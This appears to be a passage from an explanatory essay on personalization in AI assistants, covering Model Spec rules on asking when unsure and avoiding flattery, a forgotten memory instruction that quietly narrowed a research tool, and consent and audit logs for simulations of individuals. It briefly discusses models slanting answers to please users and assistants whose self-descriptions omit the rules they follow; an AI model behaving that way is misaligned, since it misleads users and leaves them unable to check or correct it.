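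The Spec's guidance on when to ask resembles the cost rule but doesn't use numbers. According to KIberblick, the model should state its assumption or ask if something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details on a bill have changed. Fraud may be unlikely even then, but it would be far worse for the user than an extra question.

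Another rule forbids flattery. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should adapt its style to people's preferences but approach questions objectively by default. The nurse may ask for an argument from a religious point of view, but the model shouldn't slant its answer just because it thinks she wants that.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. The letter to the senator is fairly easy because the user said which side she was on. If she had asked only for "a letter about welfare", she wouldn't have told the assistant her position, and it should have asked, because simulations predict individual views poorly. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. Dey and colleagues tested eight models, and an earlier OpenAI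 model, GPT-5.4, did best but wrote a suitable reply in only 62% of the uncertain cases.

### Correction and consent

The nurse can correct a profile only if she can see it, and its mistakes may not show in the replies. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an AI research tool that Illingworth had told to fetch only peer-reviewed work. The instruction stayed in the tool's memory file for months while much of the best work in the field came out as preprints and company white papers. Illingworth didn't notice because the only symptom was the absence of papers Illingworth didn't know about. Asking the tool to describe its rules would not have exposed the instruction, and Illingworth found it only by reading the file.

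A preference the assistant inferred would be even easier to miss, since she never wrote it down. The assistant could show her which remembered preferences affected an answer and offer the answer it would have given without them. KIberblick reports similar aims in the Spec: users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. A log of the memories the assistant used would be better evidence than its explanation, which could be mistaken.

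Park told Stanford University's AI institute (HAI) that a simulation, like a person's genomic data, should belong to and be controlled by the person it represents. HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes how his team tries to ensure this by giving participants an audit log of what their simulations are doing and letting them withdraw consent. Withdrawal is simple when the model reads a transcript, which the team can delete, but harder if developers have already trained a model on the transcript, because they can't just delete one person's contribution from its weights.

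People differ in how much they will allow. Among Chan and colleagues' participants, 37% were comfortable sharing data to make their simulation more accurate and 31% were uncomfortable. Only 6% trusted it fully, and 42% wanted to monitor its decisions. An assistant should therefore ask permission separately for each kind of use. Someone who lets it match her tone hasn't agreed to let it negotiate for her. She may also tell it things she doesn't want others to know. In an example from the Spec, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

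The nurse also cannot consent for her brother. She describes his years on benefits in her interview, and he never agreed to be in it. KIberblick advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of an AI system's memory. Deleting her remark about him would protect him, but it would also remove the best clue to her view of welfare.
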